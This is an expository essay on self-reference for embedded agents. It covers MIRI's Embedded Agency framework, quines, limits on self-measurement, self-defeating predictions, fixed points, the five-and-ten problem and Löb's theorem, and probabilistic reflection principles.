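# Self-reference in embedded world-models: when an agent's map must contain itself

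## Embedded agents and the limits of a complete self-model

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information and selects actions in pursuit of a goal. To select well, it needs a world-model, or "map", which is whatever it uses to represent and predict the world. Most formal theories place the agent outside the world it models, like a player outside a video game, but people, robots and computer programs are all inside the world. If an agent inside the world models all of it, the model must include both the agent and the model itself, since both are part of the world.

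Much of the current vocabulary for this problem comes from "Embedded Agency", an informal survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of safe AI. According to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page, they first released it in 2018, followed it with a lightly rewritten paper in early 2019, and substantially revised every version in August 2020. They added the passage on self-reference after the first posting but before the 2020 revision, since the change list in *Updates and additions to "Embedded Agency"* includes a rewording of one of its sentences. In the older wording, the map, being in the world, might implement "some function"; in the newer wording, "different maps create different worlds". The newer wording describes the problem more exactly, since what there is to describe can depend on the description.

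*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys four problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, even in theory. Decision theory is the problem of saying what choosing well means for an agent that is part of its environment, and embedded world-models is the problem of modelling a world larger than the modeller. Robust delegation is the problem of handing goals on to a more capable successor, and subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. Self-reference falls under embedded world-models, although the paper describes the four problems as heavily entangled.

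### Dualistic and embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant explain the contrast between dualistic and embedded agents with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He is a dualistic agent, which means he stands outside his environment and connects to it only through fixed inputs and outputs, in his case the screen and the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself because he is not part of the game. Emmy is an embedded agent who lives in the real world. Her choice of action is part of the environment she is trying to predict. She is smaller than that environment and made of the same material, so the parts she thinks with can change or break like anything else.

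The standard mathematical model of Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives each program that could be producing its observations a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so a world that contains an AIXI agent is in general not among those AIXI considers.

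AIXI learns by Bayesian updating, and the rest of the subject leans on that idea. The agent starts with a prior, which is a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence comes in. On seeing evidence e, it revises the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / P(e)

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with prior probability 1/2 each. One toss that lands heads raises the probability of "two-headed" from 1/2 to 2/3, and a single tail lowers it to 0. This kind of learning only moves probability among the hypotheses the agent started with. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* treats each hypothesis as an expert and points out that, even if none of them is true, the agent's total log loss can exceed any expert's by at most the logarithm of one over that expert's prior weight. For an expert with prior weight 1/8, that is 3 bits. But without the true hypothesis,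 the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated and may oscillate forever. Many proofs therefore assume that the prior includes the truth, an assumption that is much harder to meet when the world includes other agents.

Emmy, the embedded agent in MIRI's "Embedded Agency", has trouble even storing a hypothesis. Each one describes a whole possible world, including her, and she has to store it somewhere in herself. The paper argues that to model the environment in every detail, she must model herself in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as she is.

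A complete self-model could mean a model of the agent's program text, its exact current state, or its future behaviour. The claim that an agent cannot contain a complete model of itself is wrong about program text and right, with qualifications, about the current state. It mostly misses the difficulty with future behaviour.

### Program text

A program that tries to print itself by quoting itself seems to face a regress, since the quotation would have to include the quotation. A quine, which is a program that can produce or use its own full source code, gets out of this by using one piece of text twice. Here is one in the language Python:

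```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap (the symbol %r) where the template belongs. The second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. The template takes up 19 of the program's 36 characters. The program uses it both as the pattern and as the text inserted into the pattern, so the template never contains itself.

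Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalizes the trick. Let f(x, y) be any computation that takes a program text x and an ordinary input y. Then there is a program e which, given y, computes f(e, y), so e behaves as if it had been given its own source code. To construct e, for any program x that takes two inputs, let D(x) be the program that results from fixing the first input to x's own text. Let p be the program that, given x and y, computes f(D(x), y), and let e be D(p). Running e on y is then the same as running p on the pair (p, y), which yields f(D(p), y) = f(e, y).

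Self-description alone does not produce a contradiction or an infinite object. With a little extra code, an agent can access its complete source code and reason about it as it would about any other text. Demski and Garrabrant rely on this in one of their worked examples, where an agent's program and its universe's program refer to each other by quining.

A program can infer its own source code. In *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a "gauguine", a probabilistic program that guesses its own source code using only its earlier guesses as evidence. For each candidate program, it computes how likely that candidate would have been to make each past guess, given only the guesses before it, and updates by Bayes' rule. At first it favours the simple but false hypothesis that it ignores its history and guesses at random. Then a subtler false hypothesis becomes more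 probable, that it treats its past guesses as independent of one another. After about ten guesses, the true source code usually becomes the most probable candidate, and the gauguine almost always guesses it within fifteen.

Chandra and colleagues present this partly as an answer to an old worry that a mind simple enough to understand would be too simple to understand itself. They reply that a self-representation need not be explicit. The gauguine carries a short grammar that generates a very large space of programs, and it uses evidence to pick out one of them. That seems right as far as it goes, but the grammar was built in and was general enough to include the right program, so the gauguine's prior gave that program some probability, however minuscule, from the beginning. The gauguine also found only its source code, which leaves out whatever is in memory at the moment and cannot show that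 the hardware is running it faithfully.

### Present state

A self-model with fewer bits than the agent cannot always identify the agent's exact state. Suppose an agent consists of 3 bits, 2 of which hold its self-model. The agent has 2³ = 8 possible states, but the self-model has only 2² = 4 possible contents. Under any code, at least two states must share the same self-model, so the self-model alone cannot distinguish them. In general, an agent of n bits with a self-model of m bits has an average of 2^(n−m) states for each possible model, which is 1,024 states when the model is ten bits smaller than the agent.

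If the self-model uses all 3 bits, its 8 states match the agent's 8 states one to one, but only trivially, because the agent's state is then a record of itself. The agent has no bits left to store a procedure for consulting the model or to represent the rest of the world.

Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved more generally that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or at random. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, restates the reasoning for an observer O that is part of a larger system T. Anything O can tell about T at a given moment must be reflected in O's own state, so O's information about T is a map from states of T to states of O. O cannot distinguish two states of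 T that leave O in the same state, and in any non-trivial case at least one such pair exists. For classical systems, this is simply because O has fewer degrees of freedom than T. The 3-bit argument is the same reasoning with the self-model as O and the whole agent as T. Mayburov disputes Breuer's conclusions about quantum measurement, but this dispute does not affect the classical case.

The assumptions are mild. The observer must be a proper part of the system, and its information must reside in its own state. The counting version also requires every combination of bits to be possible. If the wiring of the 3-bit agent always kept the third bit equal to the second, only 4 of the 8 states could occur, and a 2-bit self-model would identify each of them exactly. This version also requires the agent to be finite, because an infinite object can have a part that matches the whole point for point,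 as some fractals do.

Even where the theorem fully applies, it proves less than the slogan implies. It shows that an agent cannot distinguish some pair of states from inside, but not that the difference between them matters to the agent. A self-model can be compressed or approximate and still be right about battery charge, location and current plan.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, reaches a similar conclusion without a counting argument. He asks whether an observer could check, by its own observation, that it observes some property of itself perfectly. He requires a perfect observer to have a counterpart state in which it gives the opposite answers. In that state, an observer that reports "I am not a perfect observer" would be reporting correctly, and so would be perfect. Aerts compares this to the liar paradox and infers that no observer can perfectly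 observe its own state. The proof depends on the requirement about opposite answers, which the counting argument does not need. Aerts adds that real observers can still be right with high probability about many properties, and that a second observer can confirm that the first was right, though the second then faces the same question about itself.

Two works from 2026 attribute the limit to physics rather than paradox. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) attributes it to coarse-graining, the lumping together of many microscopic states under one stored description. Two microstates with the same description can develop differently, so a system that has only the description cannot always predict even its own large-scale future. In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) consider an observer whose record is its entire state. Their toy world contains classical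 particles with deterministic laws, and its observers learn only by interacting physically with other systems. If the observer starts with partial information about the state of its measuring equipment, it can learn at most half of another system's variables, even with full access to its own state. Some limit also remains for such an observer if repeated measurements must give the same result. The model is narrow, with essentially linear dynamics, but it shows that perfect access to oneself does not guarantee complete knowledge of the world.

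### A self-model that unfolds on demand

MIRI concedes in its own text that an agent smaller than the world might still have the right world-model, which further weakens the slogan. Because a short description can specify something enormous, the agent could know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agency, grants that his world-model must contain a model of him, and therefore a copy of itself. But he argues that one can write such a model the way one writes a program, and then make it a quine, a program that outputs its own source code. He starts with the causal model, a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. He lets a causal model call other models, or itself, as a program calls a subroutine. For example, a model of the factorial function needs only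 a few lines, which say that the value at 0 is 1 and the value at n is n times whatever the same model gives for n − 1. Written out for n = 3, this becomes a chain of four blocks, and for n = 1,000 a chain of 1,001, but the stored model is the same few lines in both cases.

A self-containing world-model would work in the same way. It would have an entry for the agent, and within that an entry for the agent's world-model. This inner entry would hold a pointer back to the top of the whole model instead of a full copy. The agent evaluates lazily, meaning that it computes a part of the model only when it needs that part to answer a question. It can predict tomorrow's weather without following the pointer, and it follows the pointer once to answer what it expects the weather to be.

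The pointer removes the infinite regress. Nothing infinite has to be stored, and the copy inside the model is exact because it is the model. The counting argument still applies, however. The pointer reproduces the model's contents but not the exact state of the hardware that holds them. Wentworth's abstract models leave out most of the low-level physics, and he accepts that a map of New York cannot hold the microscopic configuration of its streets unless the territory has some symmetry to exploit.

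Wentworth's construction shows that a finite model can contain itself, but leaves most of the problem of how to use it unsolved. Answering some questions requires following the pointer only a few times. Others, such as "what will I conclude when I finish answering this question?", can require following it for ever unless there is a stopping point, like the value at 0 for the factorial. Wentworth leaves open which questions the agent can answer even in principle, and how fast. He expects that game theory points to a whole class of optimisation questions with efficient answers, but finds it unclear how to pose them so that the procedure is both correct and certain to halt. The agent also needs a way to specify which block a measurement concerns when that block is deep in a chain it has never written out, and Wentworth had only a sketch of how to do this.

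A commenter suggested to Wentworth that an agent could treat itself as a black box, with no model of its insides and so no copy of its world-model. Wentworth agreed that this is possible in theory, but replied that the agent would still need a functional self-model, one that links its inputs to its outputs, to predict anything its own actions might affect. He also wants a model that can cover any part of the world. If the agent comes across a scan of its own brain, it should be able to learn from it, and an agent committed to the black box would have to ignore the scan. This reply seems sound for an agent like Emmy, whose insides can be damaged or altered, though a black box is probably fine for a thermostat.

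An agent's future behaviour is hard to predict from its self-model partly because the model is limited in size, and a detail it omits today can affect what the agent does tomorrow. But even if the agent's program and current state are tiny and it stores both in full, its forecast of its next move can be wrong if the move depends on the forecast. For example, a device that reads the forecast and does the opposite will make it false, however much memory is added.

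## Predictions that change what they predict

In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone wants to map the final route of a road that a crew is still building. The crew will see the map and then deliberately build a different route, so any map they are shown will be inaccurate, although anyone can map the road once it is finished. The mapmaker may even know in advance where the road will go. If the only possible routes are the valley and the ridge, and she has drawn the valley, she can be sure the crew will choose the ridge, but she cannot put that knowledge on the map they read.

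The road example resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is not true". If the sentence is true, then it is not true. If it is not true, then it describes itself correctly, so it is true. *The Open Universe*, by the philosopher Jenann Ismael, gives a case between the liar and the road example. Someone asks a computer whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the right answer was "yes", and vice versa. Yet the question is about an ordinary physical fact, the word on a screen, and any other computer could answer it truthfully.

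### The diagonal argument

Diagonalization turns the road example into a proof that no program correctly predicts every program. Let A be any proposed predictor. It takes the text of a program, runs for a limited time, and outputs 0 or 1 as its forecast of that program's output. Now write a program D that does the following:

1. D obtains its own source code, as a quine does.
2. D runs A on that source code and reads the forecast.
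3. D outputs 1 if the forecast was 0, and 0 if the forecast was 1.

A is therefore wrong about D. The recipe doesn't depend on how A works, so it can produce a program that defeats any other predictor too. More computing time does not help A, because D runs A to the end and then takes one more step. But no single program defeats every predictor. A different predictor may forecast D correctly and fail on the program built to defeat it.

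One of the argument's three premises is that the forecast reaches the system before the system acts. The mapmaker could be right if she locked her map in a drawer. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) considers a box that flashes red or green, whichever colour the predictor does not name. Such a box is easy to build, but it cannot defeat a predictor that keeps its forecast secret. Secrecy works only if the system cannot calculate the forecast itself. In Michael Scriven's 1965 version, the device has the same information as the predictor and simulates its calculation, so the outcome can depend on which is faster.

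Engineers can also prevent a forecast from influencing the event it predicts. Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, propose an experiment in which a single photon passes through an interferometer and a predictor forecasts which of two detectors will click. A controller reads the forecast and sets the phase of the light so that the other detector clicks. To prevent this, they recommend hardware that stops a description of the current run from influencing that run's controls. The predictor can still log its forecast or use it to adjust later runs, and ordinary sensor feedback is unaffected. The error-correction systems they examine already meet this condition, because those systems work from measurements and have no access to their own programs.

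The argument also assumes that the system can do the opposite of what is forecast. An eclipse can't, so it happens as forecast whether or not astronomers publish the date. Some systems even conform to the forecast. For example, if someone asks a computer which word it is about to display, any word it displays in answer is correct.

The remaining premise is that the forecast is definite. Wani and colleagues point out that choosing 0 or 1 at random doesn't help the predictor, because the device reads whichever bit the predictor produces and reverses it. Announcing a probability is more promising, since neither outcome flatly contradicts a forecast of 50%. The predictor could also avoid being wrong by giving no forecast, but then it would no longer be a predictor.

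Even if all three premises hold, the result concerns only the worst case. D is constructed to make A fail, and A may predict almost everything else correctly.

### Predictors inside the physical world

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate the entire future from them. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proved that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives the simplest version of the proof.

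Wolpert starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on that set. X gives the device's setup, including the question under consideration, and Y gives its answer, 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The device infers a variable if, for each value the variable can take, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "does the variable have this value?" To infer whether the sky will be cloudy at noon, for instance, the device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "will it be cloudy?" and another for "will it be clear?"

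No device can infer its own answer, Y, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. To do so, the device would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "is your answer no?" In any history with that setup, Y would have to be 1 exactly when Y is −1, which is impossible.

The unanswerable question can also be about the outside world. Let V be the set of states the universe could be in at noon if the intellect is thinking "yes" at 11 o'clock. Suppose that earlier in the morning the intellect is asked whether the universe will be outside V at noon. If it is thinking "yes" at 11, the universe will be inside V, and if it is thinking "no", the universe will be outside V, so both answers are wrong.

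This argument works in a finite, deterministic universe and for devices more powerful than any computer. The device does not need access to its own source code, so the quine step is unnecessary. Building a helper to answer the troublesome question does not solve the problem, because the intellect and its helper together form a new device with its own troublesome question. Wolpert also proved that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice's answer is "yes", and Alice has to say whether Bob's answer is "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right.

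Wolpert calls some of these proofs almost trivial, and they rule out only a narrow range of predictions. The first theorem guarantees only that there is some variable the device cannot infer. The variable used in the proof is the device's own answer or something that carries information about it, so the device may still be able to predict tomorrow's weather. The theorem also doesn't apply to an intellect outside the universe, which is one way to read Laplace.

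If determinism is true, a predictor that knew the whole past should know which light on the red-and-green box will flash. Ismael replies that no predictor inside the universe can know enough. However many past events it has recorded, Newton's laws allow a given event to happen or not, because something unrecorded might still intervene. The recorded past settles the future only if the record is complete, and nothing in the record can establish that it is. This explains why determinism does not guarantee a perfect predictor, but the problem with the box does not depend on the predictor's ignorance. A predictor that knows the wiring perfectly, and knows which colour it will announce, knows that the other one will flash.

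Ismael argues that people are in a similar position with respect to their own futures. Until the last moment, someone deliberating can treat any prediction of her decision as a reason to decide differently. For example, she may settle on the cautious option, then angrily do the opposite when her partner says he knew she would choose it. Ismael calls this interference and, in *Author Response to Commentaries* (2024), contrasts it with ignorance and disturbance. We are ignorant of a fact when it exists but something blocks our view of it. A gauge that lets air out of a tyre disturbs what it measures, so it gives a false reading of the pressure that existed before the measurement. But when an election forecast affects how people vote, there is no result independent of the forecast for it to get right or wrong.

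From this she concludes that an agent cannot form stable knowledge of its own future, and that the future is in a real sense open. Zhu, one of the critics, objects that she infers an instability in the facts from an instability in how things appear. That objection seems to have some force, since the box flashes a definite colour whatever anyone predicts. Her claim about knowledge is easier to defend, but it too needs qualifying, because whether a belief about one's own future is stable depends on how the belief affects that future. Someone who likes coffee and predicts that they will have some at nine, for example, has no reason to prove themselves wrong.

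### Fixed points

We can write that response as a function. Let p be the probability that a forecaster, who may be the agent itself, assigns to some act. Let f(p) be the act's actual probability once the forecaster has settled on p. A fixed point is a value of p for which f(p) = p, so the forecast is still correct after the world has responded to it. If the forecast has no effect, f is constant and its only fixed point is the correct forecast.

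Suppose first that f(p) is 1 when p is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This is the contrary box with a probability as its input. Since f takes only the values 0 and 1, only those could be fixed points, but f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, so every forecast is wrong.

When the response is contrary but gradual, as with f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p, a forecast of 0 makes the act 90% likely and a forecast of 1 makes it 10% likely. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.8p gives the only fixed point, p = 0.5. A forecaster can find it by trial and error, using each resulting probability as the next forecast. Starting from 0.9, the next forecasts are 0.18 and 0.756, each a fifth closer to 0.5 than the one before. Wolpert rejects as simply false some philosophers' claim that a prediction can never allow for the effect of its own announcement, since adaptive control theory, the engineering of systems that adjust as they learn, deals with such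 effects.

The function f(p) = p² has two fixed points, 0 and 1. It could describe a meeting that needs two people, each of whom independently turns up with probability p when told that the meeting will happen with probability p. Both people come if told the meeting is certain and stay away if told it is impossible, so either prediction comes true.

A continuous f always has at least one fixed point. On a graph of f(p) against p, the fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal f(p) = p. Because f(p) is a probability, the curve cannot start below the diagonal at p = 0 or end above it at p = 1, so a continuous curve must meet it. The jumping response has no fixed point because it drops from above the diagonal to below it without passing through the points in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to many probabilities at once. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements,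 self-inspection and self-representation*, states the diagonal argument in a general form where a "switch" replaces the act of doing the opposite, and the proof requires only that the switch have no fixed point.

A fixed point may exist and still be hard to reach. If the jump is replaced with a steep ramp that falls from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, there is a fixed point at 0.5. But a forecast of 0.501 makes the act's probability 0.45, and a forecast of 0.45 makes it 1. A box that read its dial with slight random error would have roughly this kind of ramp, while one that received the exact digits could still have a jump. Even at the fixed point, the forecaster learns only that the act happens half the time, not whether it will happen today.

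When there are several fixed points, a forecaster cannot use accuracy to choose between them. "The meeting is certain" and "the meeting is impossible" would both be correct if announced, so the forecaster determines the outcome by choosing which one to announce. Demski and Garrabrant note that a powerful predictor could control a person by choosing which self-consistent prediction to reveal, but that the person also has some power, having chosen how to respond to each prediction.

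In 2023 Demski described one proposal for making this choice, called fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT. The agent starts with its own estimate of f, that is, of how the world responds to its beliefs. Among the beliefs that are fixed points of that estimate, it adopts the one with the highest expected utility. An agent that wants the meeting to happen would therefore believe that the meeting is certain to happen, and it would be right. The same rule can cover ordinary action. If a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is confident that it will, the robot can move by choosing to believe that the motor will run.

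Demski doubts that an agent could learn f reliably enough for this to work. Suppose the truth is f(p) = p², and the agent gives half its weight to that hypothesis and half to the false hypothesis f(p) = p/2. Its combined estimate is p²/2 + p/4, whose only fixed point between 0 and 1 is 0, so the agent settles there. Both hypotheses then predict that the meeting will not happen, and it does not, so the agent cannot learn from observations at 0 that it has overlooked the better fixed point at 1. Approaching 1 gradually does not help either, because a belief of 0.99 produces a probability of about 0.98, and the evidence keeps lowering the belief.

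Demski expects that agents can learn fixed points that attract nearby beliefs, as 0 does here, but probably not those that repel them. He offers this as a reason for pessimism, not a proof. One possible remedy is to bias forecasts towards good outcomes. For example, a news channel whose forecasts of bank runs help cause them could lower its figures by 10%. But viewers who noticed would add the 10% back, and the channel would no longer be reporting what it believed.

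### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also confirm a bad belief by logic alone. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. To compare the options, it would normally calculate the probability of each payoff given each act, where the probability of B given A is P(A and B) / P(A). If the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will not take the $5, the formula gives 0/0 for that act, so the probability of any payoff given that act is undefined.

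Demski and Garrabrant replace probabilities with proofs. Their agent and its universe are two programs, each with access to the other's source code. The universe pays out whatever amount the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the procedure looks foolproof.

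The reason is Löb's theorem: if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true". The system can prove that if S is provable, so is P, because it could combine S with the fact that S is provable. By assumption, it also proves that if P is provable, P is true. It therefore proves that if S is provable, P is true. This is equivalent to S, so the system has proved S. It can then prove that S is provable, and P follows.

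In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable, with a proof short enough for the agent's search to find.
2. The agent finds a proof that $5 pays more than $10, so it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the second half of P is true as well.
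5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this itself from the two source codes.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent's search finds a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The system has proved a true statement, that if the agent takes $10 it gets $0, but the statement is true only because the agent does not take $10. For the same reason, it is true that if the agent takes $10 it gets a million. The agent mistakenly treats such a statement as information about what would happen if it chose differently. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof spurious.

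In the road example, any belief the crew can read undermines itself, so the mapmaker has no stable belief available. The five-and-ten agent does have a stable belief, but it costs the agent $5. The mapmaker at least finds out that her map was wrong. The agent never sees what would have happened if it had taken the $10, and thinking further only leads it back to the same proof.

The obvious repairs help only partly. An agent that searches for proofs from the shortest up, and acts on the first informative one, does take the $10 in this simple universe because the genuine proof is very short. But if the universe's program is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first. Making the agent uncertain about the set-up is not enough, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still make the same mistake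 when reasoning about the case where it does. Making it uncertain about its own hardware is not enough either. An agent might always turn left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so expects turning right to go badly.

A stronger remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns from experience how much taking the $10 pays. This often works, but a random act can have different consequences from a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. One random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it or would dismiss it as a freak event. An applicant who concluded from this that stealing pays, and made it a policy, would not get the job.

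## Consistent beliefs about one's own beliefs

The contrary box makes any forecast of its own colour false. A sentence about a belief can make that belief false in much the same way. For example, if an agent believes "you do not believe this sentence", the sentence is false. An agent that models itself needs some attitude to such sentences. Its beliefs are reflectively consistent if they satisfy a reflection principle, a rule that the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs must match the beliefs it has.

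"Reflective consistency" has another meaning when it describes agents. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with a research project, Demski uses it for an agent that would not replace its own way of making decisions if it had the chance. He thinks this requirement rules out most existing decision theories. An agent can be reflectively consistent in one sense and not the other. For example, someone who knows how gullible she is and would take a pill to cure it has accurate beliefs about her own beliefs, but she would change how she forms them.

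### Tarski's theorem

In 1936 the logician Alfred Tarski published a proof that a sufficiently rich language cannot define truth for its own sentences. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay that Demski co-wrote, sets out the argument. First, give every sentence φ a code number, written 'φ', so that a language about numbers can also talk about sentences. A truth predicate for the language would have to satisfy, for every φ:

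True('φ') if and only if φ

The other ingredient is the diagonal lemma, which does for sentences what quining does for programs. For any property the language can define, there is a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own code has that property. If the language could define "true", it could also define "not true", and there would be a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true". But by the rule above, L is also equivalent to "L is true". This contradiction is the liar paradox inside a formal language, and Tarski concluded from it that the language cannot define "true".

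Tarski's own remedy was a hierarchy of languages. Set theory can define truth for arithmetic, but defining truth for set theory takes a further language, and so on. That is awkward for an agent that has only one language to think in. Others use languages in which sentences like the liar are undefined, meaning neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that these languages cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and that many harmless statements about oneself become undefined along with the paradoxes.

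### Probabilities in place of truth

In the paper MIRI was announcing, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász take a different approach. A language cannot contain its own truth predicate, but it can contain a symbol for the probabilities a reasoner assigns to the language's sentences, and the reasoner can be almost exactly right about those probabilities.

The probabilities must first be coherent, which means that they satisfy three conditions:

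- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.
- For any φ and ψ, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

An equivalent definition is that P spreads a total weight of 1 over complete, consistent descriptions of the world, and P(φ) is the total weight of the descriptions in which φ is true. We can draw a description at random by going through all the sentences in order. When the sentences accepted so far neither prove nor disprove φ, we accept φ with its probability given those sentences, and accept "not φ" with the remaining probability. The finished description contains φ with probability P(φ).

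Coherence alone does not stop a reasoner from being wrong about itself. It could give φ probability 1 while being certain that it does not. The natural remedy is to demand exact self-knowledge. Write P(φ) for the probability the reasoner really assigns, and P('φ') for the reasoner's own term for that number. The demand is that for all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

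*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* shows that no coherent assignment meets this demand, using the sentence G, "my probability for G is below 1". If P(G) is below 1, the reasoner must be certain that it is, which means being certain of G, so P(G) = 1, a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the reasoner is certain that its probability for G is below 1, and the other half of the demand then makes P(G) below 1, which is also a contradiction.

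Christiano and his co-authors keep only one direction:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

It follows that if the reasoner gives any positive probability to the claim that its probability for φ lies between a and b, inclusive, then its probability for φ does lie in that range. The reasoner can therefore determine its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not always exactly.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates the result with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If the reasoner gives the sentence more than 30%, it is certain that it has done so, which makes the sentence false, so it should give it 0%. If it gives the sentence less than 30%, it is certain that the sentence is true and should give it 100%. The probability must therefore be exactly 30%. The reasoner is then certain that its probability lies within any range around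 30%, however narrow, but it is unsure which side of 30% the probability is on. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the probability is just under 30%, which would make the sentence true, and a 70% chance that it is just over.

"Just under" here means closer than any ordinary positive number. The reasoner spreads its probability over descriptions of the world that contain infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary whole number n. Under the weaker principle, P(G) = 1, so the reasoner is certain that its probability for G is slightly less than 1. That belief is false, although the error is only infinitesimal.

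### Why such an assignment exists

The response to the 30% sentence jumps from 1 to 0 at p = 0.3, and a similar jump left the contrary box without a fixed point. The weaker principle fills the gap by allowing every response from 0 to 1 at p = 0.3, because a reasoner whose value is exactly 0.3 may have any degree of uncertainty about which side of 0.3 it is on. On a graph, a vertical line now joins the two halves of the curve and crosses the diagonal at 0.3, giving a fixed point.

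Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to cases like this, in which each input has a set of permitted outputs. A fixed point is an input that is one of its own permitted outputs. In the 2013 proof, an input is a whole coherent assignment P, with a probability for every sentence. The permitted outputs are the coherent assignments that are certain of every true statement of the form "P('φ') lies strictly between a and b", where the truth of the statement depends on P. A fixed point is therefore certain of all such statements about itself, which is the weaker principle. The theorem applies if five conditions hold:

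- *There is at least one input.* The base theory, such as set theory, is consistent, so it is true in some complete description of the world. An assignment can put all its weight on that description.
- *The sets are convex*, meaning that they contain every weighted average of their members. Averages of coherent assignments are coherent, and if two assignments are certain of a statement, so is their average.
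- *The set of inputs is compact*, which here means that any sequence of assignments has a subsequence converging to an assignment in the set. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, and the coherence conditions are equations, so they still hold in the limit. Tychonoff's theorem extends the point to infinitely many sentences at once.
- *Every input has a permitted output.* Take a description in which the base theory is true and the symbol for probability refers to the values of P. All the required statements are true in it, so an assignment that puts all its weight there will do.
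- *The graph is closed.* Suppose a sequence of inputs converges to P, and permitted outputs for those inputs converge to Q. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on the inputs' values do too. The matching outputs are certain of this, and hence so is Q.

The last condition depends on the strict inequalities. If the principle also covered a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, a and b could be equal, and the reasoner would be certain of its exact probabilities. It would know that it gave the 30% sentence a probability of exactly 0.3, so it would know that the sentence was false.

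### What the theorem leaves out

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists but doesn't give a way to calculate it. No program could calculate one in full. If a program could compute coherent probabilities to any precision, one could run it on each sentence until it ruled out either 0 or 1 as that sentence's probability. This would sort all sentences into two groups, with every sentence provable in arithmetic in one and every refutable sentence in the other, which no program can do.

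*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which reports joint work with the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, constructs the next best thing, an assignment that satisfies the principle about its own defining formula and that a program can approximate with guesses that converge to the right values. The base theory might prove something about the formula that conflicts with the values the formula ought to produce. To prevent this, the definition starts with a search for any proof that the assignment will not behave in some particular way. If the search succeeds, the assignment behaves in exactly that way. A consistent theory can contain no such proof, since it could then also prove the opposite. The search therefore fails, so the theory rules out no pattern of behaviour and Kakutani's theorem applies.

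The drawback is that the base theory can prove very little about the assignment beyond generalities, which makes it less useful to an agent reasoning about itself. One commenter replied that the agent can learn the rest by observing its own probabilities and updating on them, as long as the assignment never gives certainty to falsehoods about itself. That seems reasonable, although the example of G shows that infinitesimal falsehoods are unavoidable.

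A more stubborn problem is that the reasoner cannot believe its own reflection principle. It is certain of each particular statement, such as "my probability for φ is between 0.2 and 0.4", but not of the general rule. For example, it is certain that its probability for G is below 1, which is what G states. If it also believed the general rule, it would infer that it was certain of this, and therefore that its probability for G was 1. This is a contradiction, so the reasoner must give the general rule probability 0, provided that it regards its own probabilities as coherent.

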